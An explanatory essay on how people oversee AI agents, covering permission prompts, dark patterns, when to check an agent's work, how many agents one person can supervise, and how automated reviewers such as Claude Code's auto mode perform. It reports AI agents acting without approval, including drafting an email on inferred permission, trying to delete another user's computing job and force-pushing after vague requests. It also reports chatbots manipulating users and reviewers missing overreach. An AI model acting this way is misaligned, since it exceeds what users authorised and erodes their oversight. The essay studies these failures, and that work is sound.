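The clearest documented problem is that the Claude chatbot's "Needs approval" label is misleading, because the setting doesn't always produce a prompt. When Michael and Roesner investigated an email draft that Claude had created without asking, they found the request marked in the browser's log as needing no approval. Claude said it had inferred permission from the user's request. The only other settings are "Always allow" and "Blocked", so the only way to stop Claude from using a tool without asking is to block the tool completely.

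Access can also be harder to revoke than to grant. Users could end an old Claude Cowork session's access to a folder only through the computer's operating system, where that was possible, or by uninstalling the app. Michael and Roesner also cite Zhang and Wang's survey of 18 web agents, which found that deceptive or missing options for revoking permission were widespread, as were mismatches between what users select and the authority the agent gets.

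Codex bundles decisions when it applies automated review to every tool in a session. A user who wants automated review for reading files but not for sending email has to use it for both or neither.

None of this shows that the companies meant to manipulate anyone, since software that changes every few weeks often has confusing labels and missing buttons. But these flaws affect users the same way whether or not they are intended, and a company that learns about them and keeps the design has less of an excuse.

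Offering "always allow" beside "allow once" is harder to judge. Claude in Chrome lets users apply an answer once or to a whole website, which is convenient for someone who trusts the site. The pairing becomes a dark pattern if the broad option is larger or already selected, or if "never allow" is missing. Even when the buttons are equal, users have a reason to choose the broad option because it stops the interruptions. A middle option, like the folder rules in ConLeash, lets them stop the interruptions with a narrower permission.

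Anthropic made automated review the default in Claude Code, and the cookie experiments suggest that many users will keep it. That may well be good for them, since the automated reviewer caught far more dangerous commands than people did in Anthropic's test. Anthropic announced the change, and users can switch back. A default that removed prompts without notice and hid the setting would be much harder to defend.

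### Steering that agents could add

If users can only accept or reject a whole plan, they may approve steps they don't want. Suppose a conference plan includes booking a flight the user needs today and cancelling the old room. A user who dislikes only the cancellation has to send back the whole plan, including the flight, and may decide it isn't worth the trouble. Products that let users edit or comment on plans avoid this, as long as removing a step takes no more effort than approving it.

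Prompts to change the default mode could exploit users' annoyance. An agent might wait for the fifth approval in a row and then offer to stop asking, with a large "yes" button and a small "not now". That is also a sensible time to offer a narrow rule, such as Yan's suggestion of allowing messages to one person. Users can fairly judge whether an offer is manipulative by how much it covers and whether the agent repeats it after they refuse.

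Summaries are a risk because the agent that needs approval may also write the description of its proposed action. "Tidy up a duplicate booking" sounds better than "cancel your hotel room and lose $60", and both could be true. A model could write the first version without intending to deceive. If its training rewarded finished tasks, wording that gets approved could become more common.

Models use manipulative language in ordinary conversation. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), a benchmark called DarkBench found dark patterns in roughly half of conversations across 14 models. Joshi, Adjagbodjou and Luria (2026) classify such designs in *Dark Patterns in AI Chatbots*, written for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group. 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative ‘Dark Patterns’ of AI Chatbots* reports that chatbots use people's emotions to keep them paying, sharing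 data and chatting. These studies examined conversations, so they can't show how often agents slant their requests for permission.

Users may not notice manipulation. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* cites research in which people rarely noticed that a compromised agent was deceiving them. Noticing may not protect them either, because people who recognise a manipulative design still report that it influences them, according to *AI Watchdog*. This is another reason to take a prompt's details from a separate record of events rather than from the agent, as Hossain and colleagues did in their display.

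### Watching an agent on a manipulative website

An agent that shops or books travel will also encounter other companies' dark patterns, and its user may be watching. For *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) built 16 websites with one dark pattern each. Each of 22 participants did eight tasks alone and, for another eight, watched a recording of Operator, then OpenAI's browser agent, doing the work. They could let the recording continue, which counted as approval, or skip the task if they disagreed with the agent.

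People avoided more of the manipulation when they oversaw the agent. Tang and colleagues write that oversight helped in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their published figures show better results in ten, worse in two, and no change in four where everyone avoided the manipulation anyway.

The improvement may owe a good deal to the agent. In an earlier test without a human overseer, Operator avoided the dark pattern in 11 tasks and stopped to ask the user in the other five. Grouping the human results the same way produces these averages:

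| Tasks | Avoided by people working alone | Avoided by people overseeing Operator |
|---|---|---|
| The 11 in which Operator had avoided the dark pattern itself | 90% | 98% |
| The five in which it had stopped to ask | 33% | 54% |

If the recordings matched the earlier test, people let the manipulation succeed in nearly half the cases where the agent left the decision to them. The five tasks included a pre-ticked box, a confusingly worded question and an unnecessary request to register. Only about 11 people did each task in each condition, so the percentages are rough.

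Overseers were also less likely to notice dark patterns. They said they hadn't noticed one in 66% of cases, compared with 59% when working alone. Several looked only at the item the agent had picked, and one said, "I did not even see other ones." Overseers often avoided manipulation without recognising it, because they stopped the task when the agent did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions. This is a reasonable habit, but it won't help when the agent follows a dark pattern without doing anything unexpected.

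Agents can be steered too. In the same study, an agent running on GPT-4o agreed to personalised advertising because it misread a confusing question as a requirement for subscribing to a video creator. Two other models noticed a ticked box for sharing data but left it alone because unticking it wasn't part of the task. All these models are now old, but *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) suggests that more reasoning solves only part of the problem. Agents that reasoned more were much less influenced by defaults but more influenced by information about what other people had chosen.

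A user who approved "subscribe to this channel" would not have seen the question about advertising. Action prompts would help if the software treated each consent box as a separate action. A standing rule against sharing data for advertising would help more, because it applies to every such box, however the website words it.

### Why companies may ask too little or too much

Website owners earn money from tracking, and Machuletz and Böhme point out that owners also want cookie banners to interrupt visitors only briefly. A quick "accept all" serves both aims.

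Agent companies have a similar interest in fewer interruptions. An agent that finishes a task while its user is at lunch is more useful than one that stops at the second step, and people are more likely to pay for it. Users also want fewer prompts, so cutting them isn't evidence of manipulation. Their interests differ when something goes wrong, because the company gains from every user's convenience, while the loss of money or data falls on the one user affected.

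Companies can also benefit when their agents ask for approval too often. If an agent asks about all 30 actions on the conference trip and the user approves a bad payment, the company can point to the approval. Tang and colleagues warn that without clear rules on liability, responsibility falls on end users, who are the least able to manage the risk. They call confirmations that give no useful information "blind approvals".

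A record of approvals makes this worse if it includes only the click. To judge fairly who was at fault, an investigator would also need to know what the screen showed, which option it highlighted, and how many prompts the user had already answered that day. If the record included these details, a company that had shown 200 nearly identical prompts would find it harder to blame the person who approved the last one.

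### The law on manipulative requests

European law already forbids several of these designs in requests for consent to tracking. The EU's highest court ruled in 2019 that a pre-ticked box is not valid consent. The UK's privacy regulator said in guidance the same year that a banner breaks the rules if it emphasises "agree" over "reject" or puts the option to reject in a "more information" section. *Cookiescanner* (2023) reports that Google was fined €150 million because its option to refuse appeared only after a click on the first page.

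For years, few websites followed these rules. In September 2019, more than a year after the GDPR took effect, Nouwens and colleagues used software to check 680 popular UK websites. They set three minimum conditions: visitors had to take a clear action to consent, refusing had to be as easy as accepting, and no optional boxes could be ticked in advance. Only 11.8% of the websites met all three, and half had no "reject all" button anywhere.

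The researchers recommended regulating the few companies that supply banners to thousands of websites. This approach would suit agents even better, since a handful of companies design the permission prompts that most users see. A regulator could check those prompts against the same three conditions, for example by testing whether "never" is as easy to choose as "always" and whether users can withdraw permission in as few clicks as they needed to grant it.

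But the banner rules apply to an agent's prompt only when the company relies on consent to use personal data, so they usually don't cover a prompt to approve a hotel payment. The EU's Digital Services Act also restricts dark patterns, but only on online platforms such as social networks and marketplaces, so it probably doesn't apply to most agents' own prompts. Tang and colleagues add that existing rules cover interfaces that deceive people but do little to address those that deceive an agent acting for someone.

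Two EU initiatives could change this. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed, in its Digital Omnibus package, letting people refuse cookies with a single click and barring websites from asking again for the same purpose for at least six months after a refusal. The European Parliament and the member states have to agree on the text before it becomes law. The Commission also planned to propose a Digital Fairness Act in late 2026, aimed at manipulative design in consumer services generally. That law could matter more for agents because it would cover more than consent for data.

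### One refusal for every website

A browser signal avoids the banner. The user chooses once in the browser, which sends that choice to every website, so a website's buttons and wording no longer affect the decision.

The first attempts failed because website owners had little reason to cooperate. The Platform for Privacy Preferences, or P3P, let websites describe their privacy policies in a form that browsers could read. Microsoft built it into its browsers, but most owners found it too complex, and no regulator pushed for it, according to Nouwens and colleagues.

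Do Not Track was much simpler. The browser sent a request not to track the user, but companies could ignore it, and most did. Utz and colleagues note that the advertising industry developed its own system for banners instead. The group writing the Do Not Track standard closed in 2019, and Firefox removed the setting in 2025.

When Microsoft switched Do Not Track on by default in 2012, advertisers argued that the signal no longer expressed a user's choice. Their argument had merit, but it would also invalidate most of the consent that websites collected through pre-ticked boxes.

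Global Privacy Control, a newer signal with a narrower meaning, tells websites not to sell or share the user's personal data. Some US states, including California, require companies to obey it. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle a case in which California accused it of ignoring such signals, among other violations. From January 2027, a law signed in October 2025 will require browsers to offer Californians a setting for sending an opt-out signal. The Digital Omnibus proposal would make websites in the EU accept automated signals, with an exception for media companies.

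An agent that browses on a user's behalf could send the same signal, so that fewer of the user's privacy choices would depend on how the agent answered each banner. The signal covers only the sale and sharing of data, so it would not stop the agent from buying travel insurance that an airline had already added to the basket. To prevent that, the user would need a spending rule that the agent's software enforces.

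## When to stop for a check, and how many agents one person can oversee

A spending rule can keep an agent from buying travel insurance, but it doesn't show whether the agent has booked the right dates. To check that, the user has to look at the work, which they can do after every step, at intervals, or once at the end.

Suppose the agent arranging the conference trip misreads the invitation and gets the opening day wrong. A user who checks every step sees the mistake straight away, but also has to check nearly 30 other steps. A user who checks only at the end finds a flight, a hotel and an email to the organisers that are all based on the wrong day. A checkpoint after the search and before the first payment would let the user find the mistake while it is still easy to fix.

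In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) tried nine agents and found that the agents almost never stopped to ask whether their work so far was correct. They paused mainly when they couldn't continue, for instance because they lacked a password. The researchers then watched eight people use three agents for five tasks each. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end, but one also said they would rather do a task themselves than check every step.

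### What a check involves

Participants mostly dealt with the agents' mistakes in the same four stages:

- **Confirm:** the user compares the result with what they asked for.
- **Diagnose:** if something is wrong, the user goes through the steps from the beginning until they find the first wrong one.
- **Correct:** the user tells the agent what to change.
- **Redo:** the agent repeats the wrong step and everything after it.

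Of the 40 attempts, 35 reached diagnosis and 33 reached correction. In five attempts, the participant missed an error. Two participants found it easier to fix the finished file by hand.

Users spend more time confirming when checks are frequent, but when checks are rare and something goes wrong, the user has more steps to search through and the agent has more to redo. Zhou and colleagues built a mathematical model to find the schedule with the lowest expected time.

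### Calculating the best schedule

Suppose a task has N steps, the user knows that everything up to step i is right, and the next check comes after step j. The expected time from there to a correct finish is:

$$T(i,j) = c_j + P(i,j)\,V(j) + \sum_{m=i+1}^{j} Q(i,m)\left[\sum_{k=i+1}^{m} d_k + f_m + \sum_{k=m}^{j} e_k + V(m-1)\right]$$

- $c_j$ is the time the user takes to confirm the work after step j.
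- $P(i,j)$ is the probability that the agent gets every step from i+1 to j right. If $p_k$ is the probability of getting step k right, this is $p_{i+1} \times \dots \times p_j$.
- $Q(i,m)$ is the probability that step m is the first wrong one, which is $P(i,m-1) \times (1-p_m)$.
- $d_k$ is the time the user takes to inspect step k during diagnosis.
- $f_m$ is the time the user takes to explain how to correct step m.
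- $e_k$ is the time the agent takes to redo step k.
- $V(j)$ is the expected time remaining after step j if the next check comes at the best point. It is the smallest value of $T(j,k)$ over all later steps k, and $V(N)$ is zero.

The user always spends $c_j$ on the check. If the work is right, the only other time to count is the time after step j. If step m was the first to go wrong, the user inspects the steps up to m and explains the correction, and the agent redoes steps m to j. The calculation then resumes from the last correct step, so a corrected step can fail again.

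A program places the checks by working backwards from the end, where there is always a check. For each starting point, it calculates the expected time for every possible next check and keeps the lowest. Zhou and colleagues leave out $f_m$ at this stage because the user has to correct every error, no matter when they find it.

### The last two steps of an example

In the paper's example, the agent performs five steps, and confirming, inspecting or redoing a step takes one unit of time. The last two steps each have a 0.85 probability of success.

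If only step 5 remains, the user checks it once, and 15% of the time has to inspect it and have it redone:

$$V(4) = 1 + 0.15 \times (1 + 1 + V(4)), \text{ so } V(4) \approx 1.53$$

After step 3, the user can wait until the end or check after step 4 as well. With one check at the end, step 4 is the first wrong step 15% of the time, and step 5 is 12.75% of the time (0.85 × 0.15):

$$T(3,5) = 1 + 0.15 \times (1 + 2 + V(3)) + 0.1275 \times (2 + 1 + 1.53)$$

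If this is the better choice, V(3) equals T(3,5), and both come to about 2.39. With a check after step 4 as well:

$$T(3,4) = 1 + 0.85 \times 1.53 + 0.15 \times (1 + 1 + 2.39) \approx 2.96$$

One check at the end therefore takes about 2.4 units and checking after each step about 3.0. The difference comes from three possible outcomes.

| What the agent does | Probability | Effect of the extra check |
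|---|---|---|
| Gets both steps right | 72.25% | Wastes one unit on confirming |
| Gets step 4 wrong | 15% | Saves one unit, because the agent doesn't have to redo step 5 |
| Gets step 4 right and step 5 wrong | 12.75% | Costs one unit to confirm but saves one unit of diagnosis |

The extra check wastes time far more often than it saves time. If redoing a step took five units instead of one, the extra check would save about as much time overall as it takes.

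The published solution also goes straight from step 3 to step 5. For the earlier steps it places a check after step 3, which the printed equation doesn't support, so the software behind the example may use a slightly different formula.

### A test with 48 people

Zhou and colleagues then tested their schedules on 48 people from a university community. A simulated agent filled a shopping cart, edited an image and played a cooking game, in 8 to 16 steps. Each person did each kind of task twice, once with the calculated checkpoints and once with a single check at the end.

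Checkpoints cut the average time from 265 to 229 seconds, or 13.54%, and 39 of the 48 participants (81%) preferred them. Most also disagreed that the checkpoints disrupted their work. Checkpoints reduced the time by about 29% when the agent's error came early and by about 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late.

Each person did seven trials, six of which contained an error, and the comparison appears to cover only those six. At the accuracy rates Zhou and colleagues used to place the checks, about a third of runs would have no errors, and extra checks can only slow those runs down. The average saving in ordinary use would therefore be smaller, even with an agent this unreliable. The test also compared the calculated schedule only with a check at the end, so it doesn't show whether people would have done just as well with a checkpoint every four steps.

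Participants spent about 78% of the time waiting for the agent to work. They spent more time confirming when they had checkpoints, and most of the time saved came from the agent having less to redo. This helps someone who is sitting and waiting, but a person doing something else might prefer to be interrupted once, even if the agent takes longer overall.

### Better agents need fewer checks

The best number of steps between checks rises quickly as agents become more accurate. Zhou and colleagues calculated the best schedule of checks for a 16-step image-editing task at different success rates per step. When the success rate is 70% or lower, the user should check after nearly every step. The number of checks falls fast above 80%, and at 99% the user checks only at the end.

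The checks also move further apart when confirmation is slower, or when diagnosis or redoing is faster. They cluster in any part of the task that is more error-prone than the rest. For example, an agent that reads invitations reliably but often makes mistakes on hotel websites should stop more often while booking the hotel.

The paper's accuracy figures come from agents that completed about 30% of multi-step tasks. Current agents do much better, so most of the argument for using checkpoints to save time probably no longer applies to short tasks. On longer tasks, small error rates still add up. At 99% accuracy per step, an agent finishes 16 steps without an error 85% of the time, but 100 steps only 37% of the time. With the timings from the image-editing task, a check halfway through the 100 steps would easily save more time than it takes.

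### Mistakes that nobody can redo

The model assumes that the agent can fix any mistake by taking time to redo the work. Its main limitation as a guide to consent is that it doesn't cover when to ask before an irreversible act. An agent can redo a wrong image crop in ten seconds, but a non-refundable flight booked for the wrong day costs $430.

If the payment had a very high redo cost, the program would place a check just before it, and the user could catch a wrong date that the agent had chosen earlier. But every check in the model covers only finished steps, so the user wouldn't find a mistake in the payment itself, such as the wrong card, until the money had gone. Only an action prompt before the payment would prevent that.

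Zhou and colleagues suggest mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions, however accurate the agent is. Such checkpoints might be rare. For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a Claude model reviewed a sample of almost a million actions by agents using the company's models and classified only 0.8% as irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. But the Claude model couldn't always tell real actions from tests, and nearly half of the sample was software engineering, where programmers can usually undo a change to code. On the conference trip, five of about 30 actions have outside effects, and most of those would be hard to reverse.

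### What people miss when they review the work

The model also assumes that users notice when the work is wrong. Once a check has passed, the calculation treats all earlier steps as correct, and the user doesn't inspect them again. If the user has missed an error, an extra checkpoint can therefore make it harder to find later.

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies of 12 people each, all employees of a large technology company. In the first, people used Magentic-UI for three tasks at once. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price it couldn't find, and only three of the users noticed. Participants found the record of the agent's steps long and repetitive,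 and many looked mainly at the final answer.

In the second study, the researchers made three kinds of summary by hand. People recognised 65% of wrong answers when the summary listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and 39% when it showed the agent's steps as a flowchart. The comparison is rough because each kind of summary came with different tasks. But participants often said they had accepted a wrong answer because the process looked reasonable, and a flowchart makes the process look tidy.

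The third study tested a full interface that included the list of requirements and assumptions, with links to the evidence for each item. Each person judged four answers with the new interface and four with the old one, and half of the answers were wrong.

| | Old interface | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Average time per answer | 233 seconds | 221 seconds |
| Average time when the user caught an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
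| Confidence when the user missed an error (out of 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The published averages imply that the small gain in accuracy came from people rejecting two fewer correct answers with the new interface, and that they caught 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either one. With the new interface, they were also more confident about the wrong answers they accepted. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect this was because of the green ticks beside each requirement, which appeared whenever the agent had recorded the requirement as met, even if it wasn't. The study had only 12 participants, so none of these differences is certain.

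Programmers can test an agent's work as well as read about it, but they may still miss problems. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short Python tasks to do with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, visibly failed the automatic checks in two, and passed them despite a hidden defect in the other two. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

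People fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects for which there was a result and missed the other 43. In 34 of those 43 cases (79%), they rated their confidence that the code met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. In 65 of the 71 cases they did more than run the automatic checks, but many only reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own code.

In one task, the agent's code was supposed to total a member's charges, but it ignored refunds. Entering a charge and an equal refund would have exposed this, because the total should have been zero. In 35 of the 71 cases, people ran a check or asked a question that could reveal the defect, but in five of those they didn't realise what the result meant.

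Programming experience helped. Beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. People who fixed a defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who missed it.

Seeing the agent fail may make people more careful for a short time. People fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but one of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so Dissanayake and colleagues call the finding suggestive.

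Two-thirds of the agent's results in this experiment were faulty, so people had more reason to look closely than in everyday use. But one participant said the tasks felt unimportant and that they would check more in serious work.

At a checkpoint, the agent should therefore give the user something more specific to respond to than "Does this look right?" For the conference trip, it could say, "I assumed you want to arrive the evening before the opening session." The user can judge that without reading the record of the search.

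### Letting the agent run and stepping in

Many experienced users approve less in advance and watch more. According to Anthropic's figures from late 2025 and early 2026, Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was above 40%. Over a similar range of experience, the share of turns that users interrupted rose from 5% to 9%. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user.

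Anthropic concludes that experienced users have changed how they supervise, and argues against rules requiring people to approve every action. The conclusion about supervision is plausible, because someone who interrupts must be watching at least some of the time. But interruptions don't show how many problems users miss. Only about a third of interruptions corrected the agent or supplied missing technical context, and 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. Experienced users may also take on harder tasks, which would need more correction however closely users watched.

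Interrupting also works only if the user is quick enough. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, which leaves little time to notice a bad command. Even a user who notices one may be unable to stop the agent, as Summer Yue found.

Between October 2025 and January 2026, the length exceeded by only one turn in 1,000 rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, then fell somewhat. Few people would watch for 45 minutes without a break, so the agent's own decision to stop matters more in turns this long. On complex tasks, Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. In 35% of its stops Claude offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval. Anthropic can't tell whether Claude stopped at the right moments.

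*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) identifies failure to ask for help as a main limitation of agents that use websites. Its participants were happier with an agent that involved them only when needed than with one they had to monitor continuously.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that in about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026, each instruction led to about ten actions on average and sometimes more than 100. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. People who knew the subject well got about 12 actions per instruction, compared with five for novices.

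That division of decisions resembles approving a plan and leaving the steps to the agent, even when nobody has formally approved a plan. It also means that the people who delegate most are often those best able to judge the result. The February figures on automatic approval no longer describe current use, because Claude Code has since made automated review the default on its main subscription plans.

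### How many agents one person can serve

If each agent makes r requests an hour and the user takes t seconds to decide on each, one person can serve at most:

$$\frac{3600}{r \times t} \text{ agents}$$

In the experiment with four prompt displays, the median decision took 16.3 seconds with a plain prompt and 33.2 seconds with a summary of consequences. These times give the following limits, rounded down.

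| Requests per agent per hour | Agents at 16.3 seconds each | Agents at 33.2 seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 44 | 21 |
| 20 | 11 | 5 |
| 60 | 3 | 1 |

These are upper limits because they assume that the person does nothing else, never waits for a request and never receives two at once. They also don't measure the quality of the decisions. A person overseeing 11 agents would answer about 220 requests an hour and reach the fiftieth in under 14 minutes. Anthropic's testers caught very few dangerous commands after that many requests, so the person's attention would probably fail long before they ran out of time.

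Agents wait much more when they have to ask about every action. An agent that works for ten seconds between questions and waits 16.3 seconds for each answer would spend 62% of its time waiting, even if the person oversaw no other agents.

Robotics researchers worked on the same problem in the early 2000s. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, define fan-out as the number of robots one person can operate effectively at once. It depends on neglect tolerance (NT), the time a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level, and interaction effort (IE), which is roughly the time the person spends on the robot each time it needs them:

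$$\text{fan-out} = \frac{IE + NT}{IE}$$

An agent that works for three minutes between requests and needs 16.3 seconds for each answer has a fan-out of about 12. The first formula gives 11 for 20 requests an hour because it includes the time an agent spends waiting for answers in the hour. The two methods agree if the 20 requests come in an hour of actual work.

Fan-out also explains why making agents more independent doesn't automatically let one person oversee more of them. Olsen and Goodrich warn that a robot may run longer without attention but need much more effort when the person returns to it. An agent that works for 45 minutes may leave a lot to review. As a rough illustration, if the review took 10.8 minutes, the average time on task for people who fixed a hidden defect, fan-out would be about five. With a review of 5.8 minutes, the average for people who missed the defect, it would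 be nearly nine, so someone who reviews badly would appear able to oversee more agents.

Olsen and Wood tested the idea in *Fan-out* (2004) by having people race to search simulated mazes with up to 18 robots. Fan-out was 1.5 for robots that stopped at every obstacle and 5.1 for robots that could plan a route around nearby ones. With fewer obstacles, the route-planning robots reached 9.1. Making robots faster without making them more capable lowered fan-out. When one type moved five times as fast, its fan-out fell from 4.4 to 1.6 because it ran into trouble sooner. A faster agent with the same permissions would likewise make its next request sooner, leaving the user time for fewer agents.

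Olsen and Wood also split the time spent on each robot into choosing which one needs attention, remembering what it was doing, solving its problem and giving it a command. The first two take longer as the number of robots grows, so t in the first formula isn't constant. For example, a user who returns to one of eight agents first has to remember which trip it is booking.

Waiting reduces the number further. Cummings and Mitchell (2008) found in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Remote Supervision of Multiple Unmanned Vehicles* that delays in the operator's awareness of the situation cut capacity by 36% compared with a model without waiting. For AI agents, the same cut would reduce 11 to seven and five to three. Supervising vehicles is quite different from answering permission prompts, but some reduction of this kind seems hard to avoid.

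### How many agents people run at once

Most users are well below these limits. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026), a study of OpenAI's Codex, found that about two-thirds of users outside the company never had two agents working at the same time during the study period, and that most of the others never had more than two. Inside OpenAI, only 10.7% of users always ran a single agent, while 28.6% ran five or more at once at some point. Heavy users elsewhere will probably work as OpenAI's staff do, though the staff know the product unusually well.

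Some developers already run three to eight agents at once, according to accounts collected in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent* (2026). One developer saves the bigger tasks for times when they are busy with something else, such as writing an article. This uses the agents' time well, but the agents then do their longest stretches of work when the developer is least likely to be watching.

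Running several agents takes effort even without permission prompts. *ParallelPilot* (2026) interviewed 14 developers who regularly did so and found that they struggled to coordinate the sessions, monitor them and pick up where they had left off. In a test with 16 developers, a tool that supported this work made them feel more aware of what was going on and comfortable supervising more sessions. Feeling more aware is weak evidence that they would catch more errors, given how confident people were even when they had missed the hidden defects.

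Many companies limit how far an agent can go alone. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) surveyed 86 deployed systems and found that 68% could run at most ten steps before requiring user input. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites this figure as the number of steps systems ran before a person stepped in, but the survey question was more about designed limits than about what people did. Those limits have probably loosened since 2025.

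Accuracy alone doesn't determine how much people have to review. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* also describes two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. For each system to reach 76% reliability, people had to review 39.2% of the first system's work and 29.6% of the second's. One reviewer could therefore handle about a third more work from the second system. A likely reason is that it was easier to tell which of that system's results needed checking.

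People who oversee many agents can gain more from fewer requests than from faster answers. If each agent asked five times an hour instead of 20, one person could spend 33 seconds on every request and have time for 21 agents. Standing rules or an automated reviewer would have to settle each agent's other 15 requests an hour.

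## Automated reviewers that decide in the user's place

Unlike standing rules, an automated reviewer can judge requests that nobody anticipated. The best-documented example is auto mode in Claude Code. Anthropic has extended it since August, and current versions start interactive sessions in auto mode on every plan, except in organisations that use Anthropic's settings for HIPAA, the American health privacy law. Their sessions still start in manual mode.

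### How auto mode decides

According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, each action goes through a fixed series of checks, and the first one that applies settles it:

1. **The user's rules.** A deny rule blocks the action, an ask rule produces a permission prompt, and a narrow allow rule lets the action run.
2. **Routine work.** With a few exceptions, the agent can read files and edit those in its working folder without review.
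3. **The reviewer.** It judges nearly everything else, including most shell commands, requests to websites and changes to files elsewhere on the computer.

Anthropic's March 2026 engineering article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the second check lets edits through because programmers can inspect them later with version control.

The reviewer reads the user's messages, the project's written instructions and the agent's actions. The software removes the agent's explanations and the results its tools return so that neither can sway the decision, but this also removes useful facts. On the conference trip, a reviewer built this way would not see the colleague's name on the old hotel booking, because the name would be in a tool's result.

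It should still block the cancellation, because under its instructions anything the agent chooses by itself is unauthorised until the user says otherwise. In a similar example, which Anthropic adapted from its own incident log, a user said "cancel my job", and the agent searched a shared computing cluster, picked the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it. Auto mode is designed to block this, since the user may have meant a different job and the one the agent found may belong to someone else.

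Whether a user's request can override a block depends on the kind of action. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* describes "hard" blocks, such as the one on leaking data, which no request from the user can lift. The user would have to leave auto mode or run the command personally. The other blocks don't apply if the user has directly described the exact action. Asking Claude to "clean up the repo" therefore doesn't authorise a force-push, which overwrites a project's shared history, but asking it to "force-push this branch" does.

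### When the decision returns to the user

When the reviewer blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue. The user can find the blocked action in a list and let the agent retry it. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, permission prompts return. Approving the action in the prompt switches auto mode back on. If nobody is there to answer, the action doesn't run.

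Auto mode can also start after a user approves a plan. Claude Code lets the user choose between reviewing each edit and letting auto mode take over, in which case the automated reviewer checks the steps.

OpenAI's equivalent in Codex is narrower, as it judges only requests that would otherwise go to the user, mostly to do something outside the sandbox. OpenAI's *Auto-review* therefore calls it "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". Its reviewer also sees the agent's messages and relevant tool results, so it could notice the colleague's name, but the extra text might mislead it.

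Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the workload with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. The sandbox allowed 9,280 of them without review. The other 720 would each have interrupted a user in manual mode. The automated reviewer refused seven of these. The agent found another way in four of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other three.

A Codex user can overrule a refusal, but only for one retry of that exact action. The reviewer checks the retry too, taking the user's approval into account, and can still refuse if its policy doesn't let users override that kind of refusal.

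### Error rates in March 2026

Auto mode's reviewer works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. The second reasons through the actions the first flagged and allows those that seem acceptable. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' sessions and on 52 real actions in which an agent had overreached.

| | Ordinary actions wrongly blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
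|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage cut wrongful blocks from about 850 to about 40, but it also let through roughly one in nine of the overreaching actions the first stage had flagged. Anthropic therefore chose, on users' behalf, to accept more overreach in return for fewer interruptions, though many users might choose the same.

The 17% is about nine missed actions out of 52. Even with a random sample of that size, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. This sample wasn't random, because the actions came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. It therefore excludes overreach that nobody noticed, which the reviewer might miss more or less often.

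Since then, Anthropic has moved the reviewer to a newer model by default and given it more facts about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public. Anthropic reports that after these changes, the share of artificial attacks the reviewer missed in tests by Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, fell from 12% to 7%. Those attacks were more malicious than ordinary overreach, so the 7% doesn't replace the earlier 17%. Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, gave auto mode deliberately ambiguous instructions and found that it missed most of the overreach.

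### When an earlier remark seems to cover the action

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognised that the action was dangerous but wrongly decided that the user had already agreed to it. For example, a user had told the agent to "clean up the PR", a proposed set of code changes, and the reviewer took this as permission for a force-push. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the reviewer treated that approval as lasting.

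The parents at Alder Hey had the same dispute with the hospital over whether their consent to the removal of tissue included organs. A reviewer that is excellent at spotting danger can still misjudge whether a user's approval covers an action, because that depends on what the user's words meant and how broadly they applied.

When Anthropic hid the user's messages from the reviewer and showed it only the agent's actions, the reviewer missed less overreach than any other version tried, but it also blocked things that users had plainly requested. With the messages, the reviewer can recognise real consent but can also mistake vague remarks for it. Anthropic tried rewriting the reviewer's instructions and found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

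Users can help by stating limits explicitly. Qu, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, gave Claude Code pairs of harmless tasks that differed only in whether the request spelled out what the agent was authorised to do. The agent never overreached when the request included this authorisation, but did in 17.1% of cases when it was missing. This figure measures how often the agent overreached, and its closeness to the reviewer's 17% is a coincidence. Qu and colleagues also warn that an agent may only be matching its actions to the wording of the authorisation, and could therefore still misjudge anything the user forgot to list.

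### Flagged sessions from May and June 2026

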